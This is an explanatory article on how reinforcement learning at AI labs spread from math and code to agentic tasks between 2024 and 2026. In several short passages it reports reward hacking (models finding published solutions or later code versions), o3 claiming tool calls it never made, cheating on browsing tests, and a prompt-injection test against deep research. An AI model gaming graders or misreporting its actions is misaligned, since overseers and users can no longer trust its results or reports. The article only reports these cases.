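# How reinforcement learning at frontier AI labs spread from math and code to agentic work, 2024 to 2026

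## How does reinforcement learning train a language model on a task?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a system attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI companies use it in the later stages of building a large language model. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, then usually learns to imitate example answers. Imitation requires a person or another model to supply good answers, whereas RL requires only a way to score answers and a model that already gets some of them right.

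Through 2024 and early 2025 the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, applied this kind of training mostly to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Barber and Denain date the start of this work to OpenAI's o1, in an early-2026 article for the research group Epoch AI that draws on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers. The labs have since kept widening the range of tasks, which by late 2026 included whole software repositories, web search, office software and professional work. The training loop is much the same for all of these tasks.

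### One training step

Training alternates between two phases, which Wolfe's *Agentic RL* calls rollouts and policy updates. The training software picks a prompt, such as a competition math problem, and the model answers it several times. The answers differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, is a rollout. A grader then scores every rollout. For the math problem, it can compare the final answer with an answer key and give 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Finally, the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and the next step starts from the slightly changed model.

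The adjustment multiplies two quantities, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out. One is a direction: for each token in the rollout, calculus gives the change in the weights that would make the token more likely at that point. The other is a single number for how good the outcome was. In symbols,

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

where π is the probability the model gives to the token and A is the number. If A is positive, the token becomes more likely; if A is negative, less likely. Most methods also cap how far one update can move any token's probability. Nothing in the formula explains to the model why an answer was wrong. It gets a number, and whatever it learns about algebra or debugging it learns because some habits turn up more often in high-scoring attempts.

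Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, called rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. That made 8,192 rollouts per step, each up to 20,480 tokens long.

### Where the score comes from

Before the reasoning models, the score usually came from human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which output they would prefer. RL then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, so the score was only an estimate of what people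 would like. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Tulu 3* (2024) named the alternative reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* describes the two methods as using the "same policy gradient algorithms" with a "different reward source."

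A reward model is accurate on outputs like those it learned from, but training steadily moves the language model's outputs away from those. Developers of the older systems therefore added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a rule as the grader removes this concern, so the penalty can be dropped. *DAPO* also justifies using a rule on the grounds that reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Models can exploit rules too. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up a solution, or found it in a later version of the code they were supposed to repair.

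Making a result checkable can also take work, even in mathematics. Answers come as fractions, roots and formulas, and software that compares them makes mistakes. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite the questions so that each answer became an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

### The GRPO advantage

Multiplying updates by the raw score works poorly. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures would have no effect, and a success on a trivial problem would count as much as a success on a hard one. RL methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the model's expected reward, and call the difference the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value model, a separate network that predicts the eventual reward from each point in the text. The value model is typically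 about as large as the model in training, so it adds substantially to the memory and compute required.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method it introduced and DeepSeek-R1 later made widely known, samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. (In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards still came from a learned reward model; the pairing with answer keys came afterwards.) The simplest version of the advantage is the one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

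advantage of an attempt = its reward − mean reward of its group

If a model attempts one problem 8 times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25. Each pass gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes every token in a passing attempt somewhat more likely and every token in a failing attempt slightly less likely.

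The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 for 2 passes in 8. The table gives both versions for groups of eight.

| Passes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Pass, after dividing | Failure, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
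| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The table shows this effect. The sizes of the eight advantages in the group with a single pass add up to 44% of the total for an evenly split group before the division, and 66% after it. Liu and colleagues' corrected method skips the division and uses the reward minus the mean as the advantage.

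### Why a task needs a mixed pass rate

In the top and bottom rows, every advantage is zero. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the weights do not change and the computation used for the attempts is wasted. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these cases "silent groups". They become more common during training as the model masters more of its problems.

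*DAPO* keeps sampling prompts, discarding those with a pass rate of 0 or 1, until the batch is full. When the developers added this filter to their other changes, the score on a 2024 high-school competition exam rose from 42 to 50. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that such results make the method look more efficient than it is, because the reported steps leave out the discarded sampling, and the true number can be several times higher. The paper also calculates that if a model solves a task with probability p, the expected number of attempts before it has at least one pass and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 50 at p = 0.02.

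Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the practical minimum at a pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. With a 2% pass rate, a group of 8 has only about a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has about 73%. One interviewee said a task stops being worth keeping at a pass rate of around 70%. A task is therefore useful only to a model of roughly the right ability. One that is too hard today may become learnable after more training, and then too easy. To keep training, a lab needs a steady supply of harder tasks, which an answer key alone does not provide.

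### Environments, tasks and graders

Training on a math problem requires little more than a prompt and an answer key, but most other work also requires an environment in which the model can act. Barber and Denain define the environment as the set of actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, together with the files, programs or simulated applications that determine what those actions do. A task combines a prompt that sets an objective inside an environment with a grader that assesses whether, or how far, the model met that objective. The grader may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, or another language model with a list of criteria.

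One example of an environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task in it might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. Hundreds of other tasks could use the same program. A coding environment, by contrast, often holds a single task, because preparing another repository is fairly easy.

The industry uses "environment" and "task" inconsistently. Some people call one container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection of containers. In traditional RL theory, an environment also includes the scoring rule, and a task is a particular starting state. These differences make companies' published counts hard to compare. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but under a looser definition each prompt could count as a separate environment.

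The scaffold, which Wolfe and many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A sandbox is the isolated computer or container where a rollout runs.

### From one answer to fifty steps

The math problem is a single-turn task, in which the model gets one prompt, writes one response and receives one score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a special case of a decision process, one that ends after a single step. In agentic RL the process runs for more steps, and the model acts, sees part of the result, and acts again.

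Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a software project, and the model takes 50 steps. At each step it writes some reasoning and a command. The scaffold pauses the model, runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the context, the text the model can see when it picks its next token. Over time the context fills with text the model did not write, such as file listings, error messages and test results. The training software masks these tokens out of the weight update, so the model is not trained to predict what its tools will print.

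Unlike a math answer, an agent's commands can edit or delete a file that another rollout depends on, so each rollout needs its own clean copy of the environment. One team that Wolfe quotes launched 512 containers in parallel at every training iteration and crashed the software that managed them.

The score often arrives only at the end of an attempt, when the tests pass or fail, and GRPO gives every token of the attempt the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this credit-assignment problem, gives the example of an attempt that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and fails. Dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake, which would be an advantage of −0.25 in the group of eight above. Some of this should average out over many rollouts, since sound steps also appear in successful ones, but a longer rollout gives weaker evidence about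 any single step. Developers can add intermediate rewards for progress if they can measure it reliably.

Each attempt by an agent also takes much more computation. Zhang says DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 competition exam, and cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A group of eight attempts would therefore use about 184,000 tokens on an exam problem and just over a million on a software repair, and the agent also spends time waiting for programs to run. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that computation costs about $2,400 per task over the course of RL training.

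Long rollouts are also awkward for GRPO because it can't train on a group until the slowest attempt has finished, and agentic attempts vary greatly in length. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead run one rollout per prompt, train on it as soon as it ends, and bring back a value model to supply the baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, their method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while a stabilized form of GRPO reached 27.0%. The gap is modest and comes from one fairly small model, but the Chinese company Z.ai adopted the method for its much larger GLM-5.2. DeepSeek had kept GRPO for both reasoning and agent tasks in V3.2. The better choice may depend on the task. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version of the single-rollout method, without the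 pretrained value model, and found GRPO ahead on single-turn reasoning but behind on multi-turn agentic work.

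## What were o1 and DeepSeek-R1 trained on?

The first reasoning models used little of the infrastructure that long agentic rollouts require. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 that December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later published how many RL prompts it used in each subject and how it scored the responses. OpenAI's documents on o1 include neither, so most accounts of o1's training tasks are inferences.

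### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on September 12 to announce o1, credits the model's abilities to a large-scale RL algorithm that taught it to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Accuracy kept improving as OpenAI put more computation into RL and as the model spent longer on each problem. The system card that OpenAI (2024) published the same day names some data sources, such as web pages, scientific literature and paywalled archives, but these concern pre-training. Neither document lists the RL tasks, gives their number or describes the graders. The December system card for the full model, OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), describes the data in the same general terms.

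o1's benchmark results are consistent with training that emphasized math and code. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o was rated 808 and o1 1,673, which put them at the 11th and 89th percentiles of human competitors. When people compared answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some natural-language tasks. However, o1 also scored 77.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. The scores don't show whether that gain came from training on science or from transfer, an improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

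*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, is somewhat more specific. It describes o1-ioi, a model prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students. OpenAI's researchers resumed RL from an o1 checkpoint, concentrated on hard programming problems, and raised the Codeforces rating to 1,807. The evidence that o1 itself was trained with RL on contest-style problems is weaker. The researchers tested o1 only on contests held after the cut-off date of its pre-training and RL data, which suggests but does not establish that the RL data included similar problems.

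The same paper shows that o1's training included some tool use. OpenAI trained o1 to write code and run it in a secure environment, so that it could check whether a program compiled and passed the example tests before answering. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files. But it had a model that could run code before it released o1-preview, because o1-ioi also ran its own programs and OpenAI reported its contest result in the September announcement. This kind of training may therefore have started before late 2024, the date the releases suggest. OpenAI has not specified whether o1 learned this skill through RL or imitation.

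Others had to guess at the rest. Shortly after the launch, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek showed that a lab could do without such examples, but that does not establish whether OpenAI used them.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried.

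The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. For a math problem, the model had to put its answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the reference. For a programming problem, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. The format reward only required the model to place its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model at this stage because it had found that models exploit such graders during large-scale RL.

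In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and GRPO scored the attempts at each question against one another. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though the reward did not score the reasoning. In an algebra problem that DeepSeek reproduces, an intermediate version of the model writes "Wait, wait" partway through a derivation and goes back to the original equation.

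DeepSeek calls this pure RL, which is accurate for the stage after pre-training. But the base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* raises the possibility that R1's abilities come partly from this earlier training. That is compatible with DeepSeek's own argument that pre-training let the model produce plausible solutions, which RL could then identify and reinforce.

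R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep the reasoning and fix these faults. It alternated between imitation and RL, twice each.

In the first stage, called the cold start, DeepSeek trained the model to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of these started as R1-Zero outputs. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the correct and legible ones, and had DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, clean them up. Human annotators rewrote some reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to improve the user experience.

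The second stage was RL for reasoning. It used the same kinds of rule-based reward as R1-Zero and added a language-consistency reward, based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it for readability.

In the third stage, DeepSeek trained the model to imitate about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems, which DeepSeek sampled from the second-stage model and kept only if they were correct. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation, program repair and front-end web development.

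The last stage was RL on a mixture of reasoning problems and general prompts. Rules still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models scored responses to the general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model was meant to capture human preferences, but DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses, using DeepSeek-V3 to judge which response in each pair was better. DeepSeek used the general prompts and preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against the reward models could lead to reward hacking.

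The table shows the scores *DeepSeek-R1* reports for R1-Zero and for R1 after each training stage. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark of real software bugs, and AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 43.2 | 24.7 |
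| R1 after cold start | 59.0 | 1,534 | 39.6 | 50.1 |
| R1 after RL for reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| R1 after second imitation stage | 78.1 | 1,746 | 45.6 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

After the cold start, the model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the math exam. RL for reasoning recovered 15 of those points but added less than 6 on AlpacaEval. The cold start and the final stage, in which DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness directly, each added about 25 points on AlpacaEval. At least in this case, training on checkable problems did not by itself produce an assistant that judges preferred. The finished R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on the math exam, so most of the gains from the extra stages were on other measures.

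### The prompts by subject

DeepSeek gave the composition of R1's RL data in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its report that *Nature* published in September 2025. The original report did not include this information.

| Subject | RL prompts | What the model produces | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Match with a reference answer |
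| Code | 17,000 contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes | A program or corrected code | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | A choice among four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Automatic check |
| General | 66,000 for helpfulness, 12,000 for harmlessness | Free text | Two reward models |

The math problems ranged from school exams to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. Nearly half of the science questions were chemistry. The logic set contained brain teasers, ciphers and number puzzles, as well as programming problems converted into questions about what a program does with a given input.

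R1's bug-fixing tasks came from real issues on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. Each prompt included a description of the problem and the faulty source code, and the corrected version had to pass the project's unit tests, which are small programs that check individual parts of the software. R1 apparently read the code in the prompt and wrote a fix, without exploring a repository or running anything itself.

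The supplement's summary table lists 17,000 prompts for code and 66,000 for general requests, but it is not entirely clear whether those figures include the 8,000 bug fixes and 12,000 harmlessness questions. The totals also don't match R1-Zero's training schedule. DeepSeek reports that the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. At 32 questions a step, that implies about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number of reasoning prompts in the table. The table may describe only the data for the final R1.

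### Why math and code came first

DeepSeek concluded that the approach depends on "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources." The first two were unusually easy to get in math and contest programming. Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no computation, and a contest program usually runs in seconds. OpenAI gave a similar reason for studying programming contests, calling the problems "objectively gradable."

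The problems were also plentiful, because people had been writing exams and contests for decades, with answers and a wide range of difficulty. The base model could already solve about one AIME problem in six, so RL had successes to reinforce from the start. Math questions also don't require a simulated environment for the model to act in.

Even for programming problems, building the graders took work. While preparing R1's cold-start data, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, but neither site publishes its full test cases. DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate candidate tests. It then discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect ones. This method worked because the contest sites had large archives of correct and incorrect solutions, which most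 office or professional tasks lack.

Ordinary software engineering also has tests, but they take longer to run. DeepSeek lists as a limitation that large-scale RL "has not been applied extensively in software engineering tasks" because of "the long evaluation times, which impact the efficiency of the RL process." As a result, R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 on software-engineering benchmarks.

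DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time. If testing each one took ten seconds, a batch would need about 23 machine-hours. At ten minutes each, it would need about 1,365. A lab can spread the tests over many machines, but it can't update the weights until it has the scores. DeepSeek already ran its code checks while the model was generating other answers, to reduce the delay. For future versions, it proposed scoring software tasks asynchronously, so that the rest of training wouldn't have to wait, or sampling solutions and training the model to imitate the good ones.

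DeepSeek revised the paper in January 2026, but the explanation about slow evaluation in software engineering probably dates from the original release. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes it among the open challenges when summarizing what appears to be the earlier text.

 

The revised paper adds that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it is "not hard to build an RL environment" for tool use. That remark does not appear in the summary of the earlier text, so it may not reflect what DeepSeek thought in January 2025.

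### How well the label "math and code" fits

The label "math and code" describes the emphasis of R1's RL training but leaves out science, logic and preference training. Math and code made up a little over half of R1's reasoning prompts, and less than a third of all its RL prompts once general requests are included. But DeepSeek added the general prompts only in the last 400 steps, after the long runs on reasoning problems, and it presents math and coding as the main results. OpenAI probably used preference training for o1 as well, since its September system card refers to an "RLHF alignment step," meaning RL from human feedback of the kind used for InstructGPT.

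Other developers were also applying checkable rewards more widely. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to math and to instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. Earlier researchers had used verifiable rewards for math alone, and *Tulu 3* was new in making them one part of training a general-purpose model. Scores on grade-school math rose while performance on other tasks held steady.

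*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as R1, describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with RL on science, coding, general reasoning and questions about images. The Moonshot team also chose prompts by whether a grader could check the answer reliably, generated its own test cases for programming problems and ran the code in a sandbox. But it excluded multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option without sound reasoning. With four options, a blind guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. R1's 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice.

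Experiments with RL for agents are older than any of these models. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT project gave a version of GPT-3 a text-based browser, where it could search, follow links and collect quotations before answering a question. The researchers first trained it to imitate people using the browser, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. They tried RL against that reward model, but instead of using RL, their best system generated many answers and submitted the one the reward model scored highest.

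By November 2024 RL had a larger role in training agents. WebRL, a project by researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained open-weight models to complete tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. A learned model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the project generated new tasks from the ones the agent failed. The success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. That model was small and specialized for a handful of sites, whereas R1 was a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters and no access to tools.

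## When did the closed labs begin training on tools, browsing and computer use?

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, which had no access to tools, OpenAI released an agent it had trained with RL to operate a computer. By the end of July, OpenAI, Google and xAI had described using RL to train models on tasks involving tools, and Anthropic had traced a fault in its new coding model to RL.

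Closed labs keep the weights of their best models private and publish little about how they train them. The evidence comes from launch posts, interviews and system cards, which are safety reports published with a model. These sources usually contain only a sentence or two about RL. They usually name the kind of task and sometimes the grader, but they give no task counts like the ones DeepSeek published for R1. A launch date shows only that the training had happened by then, and it may have started many months earlier.

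### Computer use

On January 23, 2025, OpenAI announced its Computer-Using Agent (CUA), the model behind Operator, a product that carried out errands in a web browser, such as ordering groceries or booking a table. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the surrounding software adds a screenshot to the model's context at each step. The model reasons about what it sees and what it has already done, then chooses whether to click, scroll or type. It repeats these steps until it judges the task complete or needs the user, for example to enter a password. Because CUA works through the screen, it can in principle use any program that a person can.

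OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator's training in two short paragraphs. Supervised learning, in which the model imitates examples, taught it to read a screen and click accurately. RL then added reasoning, error correction and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. The data included public datasets, web crawls and demonstrations by human trainers of how to solve tasks on a computer. The order makes sense because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and a model that keeps missing the buttons would rarely finish a task. OpenAI does not say how many tasks it used for RL, which programs and websites the model practiced on, or how a grader decided that an attempt had succeeded.

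OpenAI's published tests suggest that CUA trained on a limited set of interfaces and that its skill carried over imperfectly to others. OpenAI ran a handful of prompts ten times each. CUA created a shopping list in a to-do app in all ten attempts, but followed a set of formatting instructions in an online HTML editor in only four. OpenAI explains that the model struggles with interfaces it "hasn't interacted much with during training."

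On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks across a whole operating system, CUA succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the previous best result and 72.4% for people. It reached 58.1% on WebArena, which uses working copies of shops, forums and similar sites, compared with 78.2% for people. On WebVoyager, a set of mostly simple tasks on live websites, it scored 87%, the same as the best agent designed only for browsing. These results don't separate the effect of RL from the effects of the demonstrations and the vision that CUA inherited from GPT-4o.

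Working only through a screen also made some tasks harder. In one safety test, the agent had to find an API key, a long string that works like a password for software, among the files on a computer. Operator never succeeded, while GPT-4o, the model it was built from, succeeded 32% of the time. When a task involved copying such a string, Operator almost always read it off the screen and made mistakes, instead of copying and pasting as a person would. OpenAI's next computer-using agent could also use a command line.

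Anthropic released a model that could use a computer, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024, three months before OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that it trained Claude on just a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill generalized to other software. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, about twice the next-best model's 7.7%. So at least one closed lab was training on computer use by the autumn of 2024, but Anthropic did not specify whether it used RL, imitation or both.

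Anthropic's surprise at the generalization is compatible with OpenAI's complaint about unfamiliar interfaces. Claude applied a skill well beyond a calculator but still failed five out of six tasks on a broad test.

OpenAI was already training agents on web tasks in 2017. That year, its paper *World of Bits* applied supervised learning and RL to these tasks and found that the agents still performed far worse than people. Casey Chu, who worked on Operator, traces the computer-use project back to about that year and gives its code name as "World of Bits 2," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*. By 2025, OpenAI could start from a model that already understood text and images.

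### Browsing and research reports

On February 2, ten days after CUA, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. OpenAI built it on an early version of o3, the successor to o1. The Portuguese edition of the launch announcement, *Apresentamos a deep research* (2025), says OpenAI trained the model on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, "using the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1." It presents deep research as a way to extend o1's reasoning to problems that require gathering information from many sources.

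OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published on February 25, 2025, reports that the company created new browsing datasets for research tasks. By attempting these tasks, the model learned to search, click, scroll and read files. It also learned to use Python in a sandbox for calculations, data analysis and charts, and to work through many websites to find a particular fact or write a comprehensive report.

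Some tasks had a known correct answer. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A language model graded both kinds, reasoning step by step to compare the response with the answer or rubric before giving a score.

This was looser than the rule-based checks DeepSeek had used in R1's RL for reasoning. Such checks work less well when the answer is the name of a person or an organization, because there could be several correct ways to write it. A model can match answers that are worded differently, and it can use a rubric to grade a report that has no single correct version.

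The disadvantage is the risk of reward hacking, which is why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its long runs. In its description of the training, OpenAI does not mention any steps it took to protect the grader, nor does it give the number of tasks, the split between answer keys and rubrics, who wrote the rubrics, or whether the model browsed the live web or saved copies.

Deep research correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, while o1 answered 9.1%. But deep research had a browser and Python during the test and o1 did not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the tools. On GAIA, a benchmark of real-world questions that require browsing and other tools, deep research averaged 67.4% on the first attempt. The previous best was 63.6%, a much smaller gap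 than the one with o1 on Humanity's Last Exam.

An agent that reads web pages also needs to ignore instructions that attackers plant in them, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI created new safety training data for this. In one test, images contained instructions to insert a random location into the final answer. The attack worked in 18.5% of attempts before OpenAI added its protections and in 2.6% afterward, although each figure comes from fewer than 40 attempts.

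### Tool use in a general-purpose model

CUA and deep research were specialized models. On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, its first general-purpose reasoning models that could use every tool in ChatGPT. They could search the web, analyze files with Python, generate images, and crop or rotate a picture while reasoning about it. OpenAI (2025) said it had used RL to teach both models how and when to use tools.

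OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the models learned when to use a tool. Scoring only the final answer could, in principle, be enough. If a model attempts a question about recent electricity prices 16 times, the attempts in which it searches the web will be right more often than those in which it relies on memory, and RL will make searching more likely on such questions. Searching adds nothing to the score on a question the model can answer unaided. OpenAI may have done something more elaborate, such as rewarding particular tool calls.

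OpenAI also reported that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still seen clear gains. The passage is about RL and apparently compares o3 with o1, so o3 seems to have used about ten times as much compute for RL. OpenAI gave no absolute figure. It also did not break the compute down by type of task, so much of the increase could have gone into more or longer attempts at math and programming problems.

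OpenAI also did not describe the tasks or graders for o3. *OpenAI's o3*, an analysis in the newsletter Interconnects, tries to infer them from the model's faults. Users and testers had noticed that o3 made up facts and sometimes reported actions it had not taken. The analysis suggests that OpenAI may have relied heavily on language models as graders, in addition to checks on math and code. A lenient grader could have rewarded some false claims, such as a report of a tool call that never happened, and the model would then have learned to repeat them.

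The suggestion is plausible because OpenAI had already used a model as the grader for deep research, which it built on an early version of o3. But the faults could have other causes, and neither the behavior nor the deep research system card shows how OpenAI graded the general model.

Giving a model a browser creates a further problem for graders that check only the final answer, because the model may find the answer already published. When OpenAI tested o3 with browsing, it blocked websites where it had seen models cheat, and it used another reasoning model to read every attempt. An attempt counted as wrong if the second model judged that o3 had opened a page whose main purpose was to give the answer. OpenAI describes these precautions for tests, but training tasks with published answers would have the same weakness.

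On May 23, four months after launching Operator, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind it with one based on o3. In an addendum to the system card, OpenAI (2025) noted that it had fine-tuned the new model with extra safety data for computer use, including examples of when to ask the user for confirmation and when to refuse.

### Software engineering

On May 16, 2025, OpenAI released Codex, a coding agent that ran in the cloud. It worked on each task in its own container with a copy of the user's repository, where it could read and edit files and run commands. Tasks usually took 1 to 30 minutes. Codex used codex-1, which OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes as a version of o3 trained with RL "on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments."

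OpenAI says it wanted codex-1 to write code that resembles what a human programmer would write and a reviewer would accept, to follow instructions precisely, and to be able to run tests repeatedly until they pass. Passing tests is an obvious source of reward, but OpenAI does not say that it used them this way. Tests also can't measure whether code is easy to read. OpenAI found that codex-1's changes were consistently cleaner and readier for review than o3's, so it probably used some other signal for style, such as a model trained on human preferences, though the announcement does not identify one.

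In codex-1's default instructions, which OpenAI published with the announcement, the company tells the model to save its work with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and warns that "only committed code will be evaluated." The warning is a small hint about grading, since it would fit a grader that inspects the saved state of the repository after the model finishes. But OpenAI could equally have chosen the wording to get tidy results for users.

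Codex-1's tasks differed from R1's, whatever the grader was. R1 apparently wrote its bug fixes without running any code, while codex-1 could explore a repository, try a change, read the error message and try again.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI combined these abilities in ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model in the o3 family that joins deep research's ability to investigate a question with Operator's ability to use websites. It also had a command line and connections to services such as Google Drive. The launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), mentions that OpenAI was already training a better version of the agent's slideshow feature but does not explain how.

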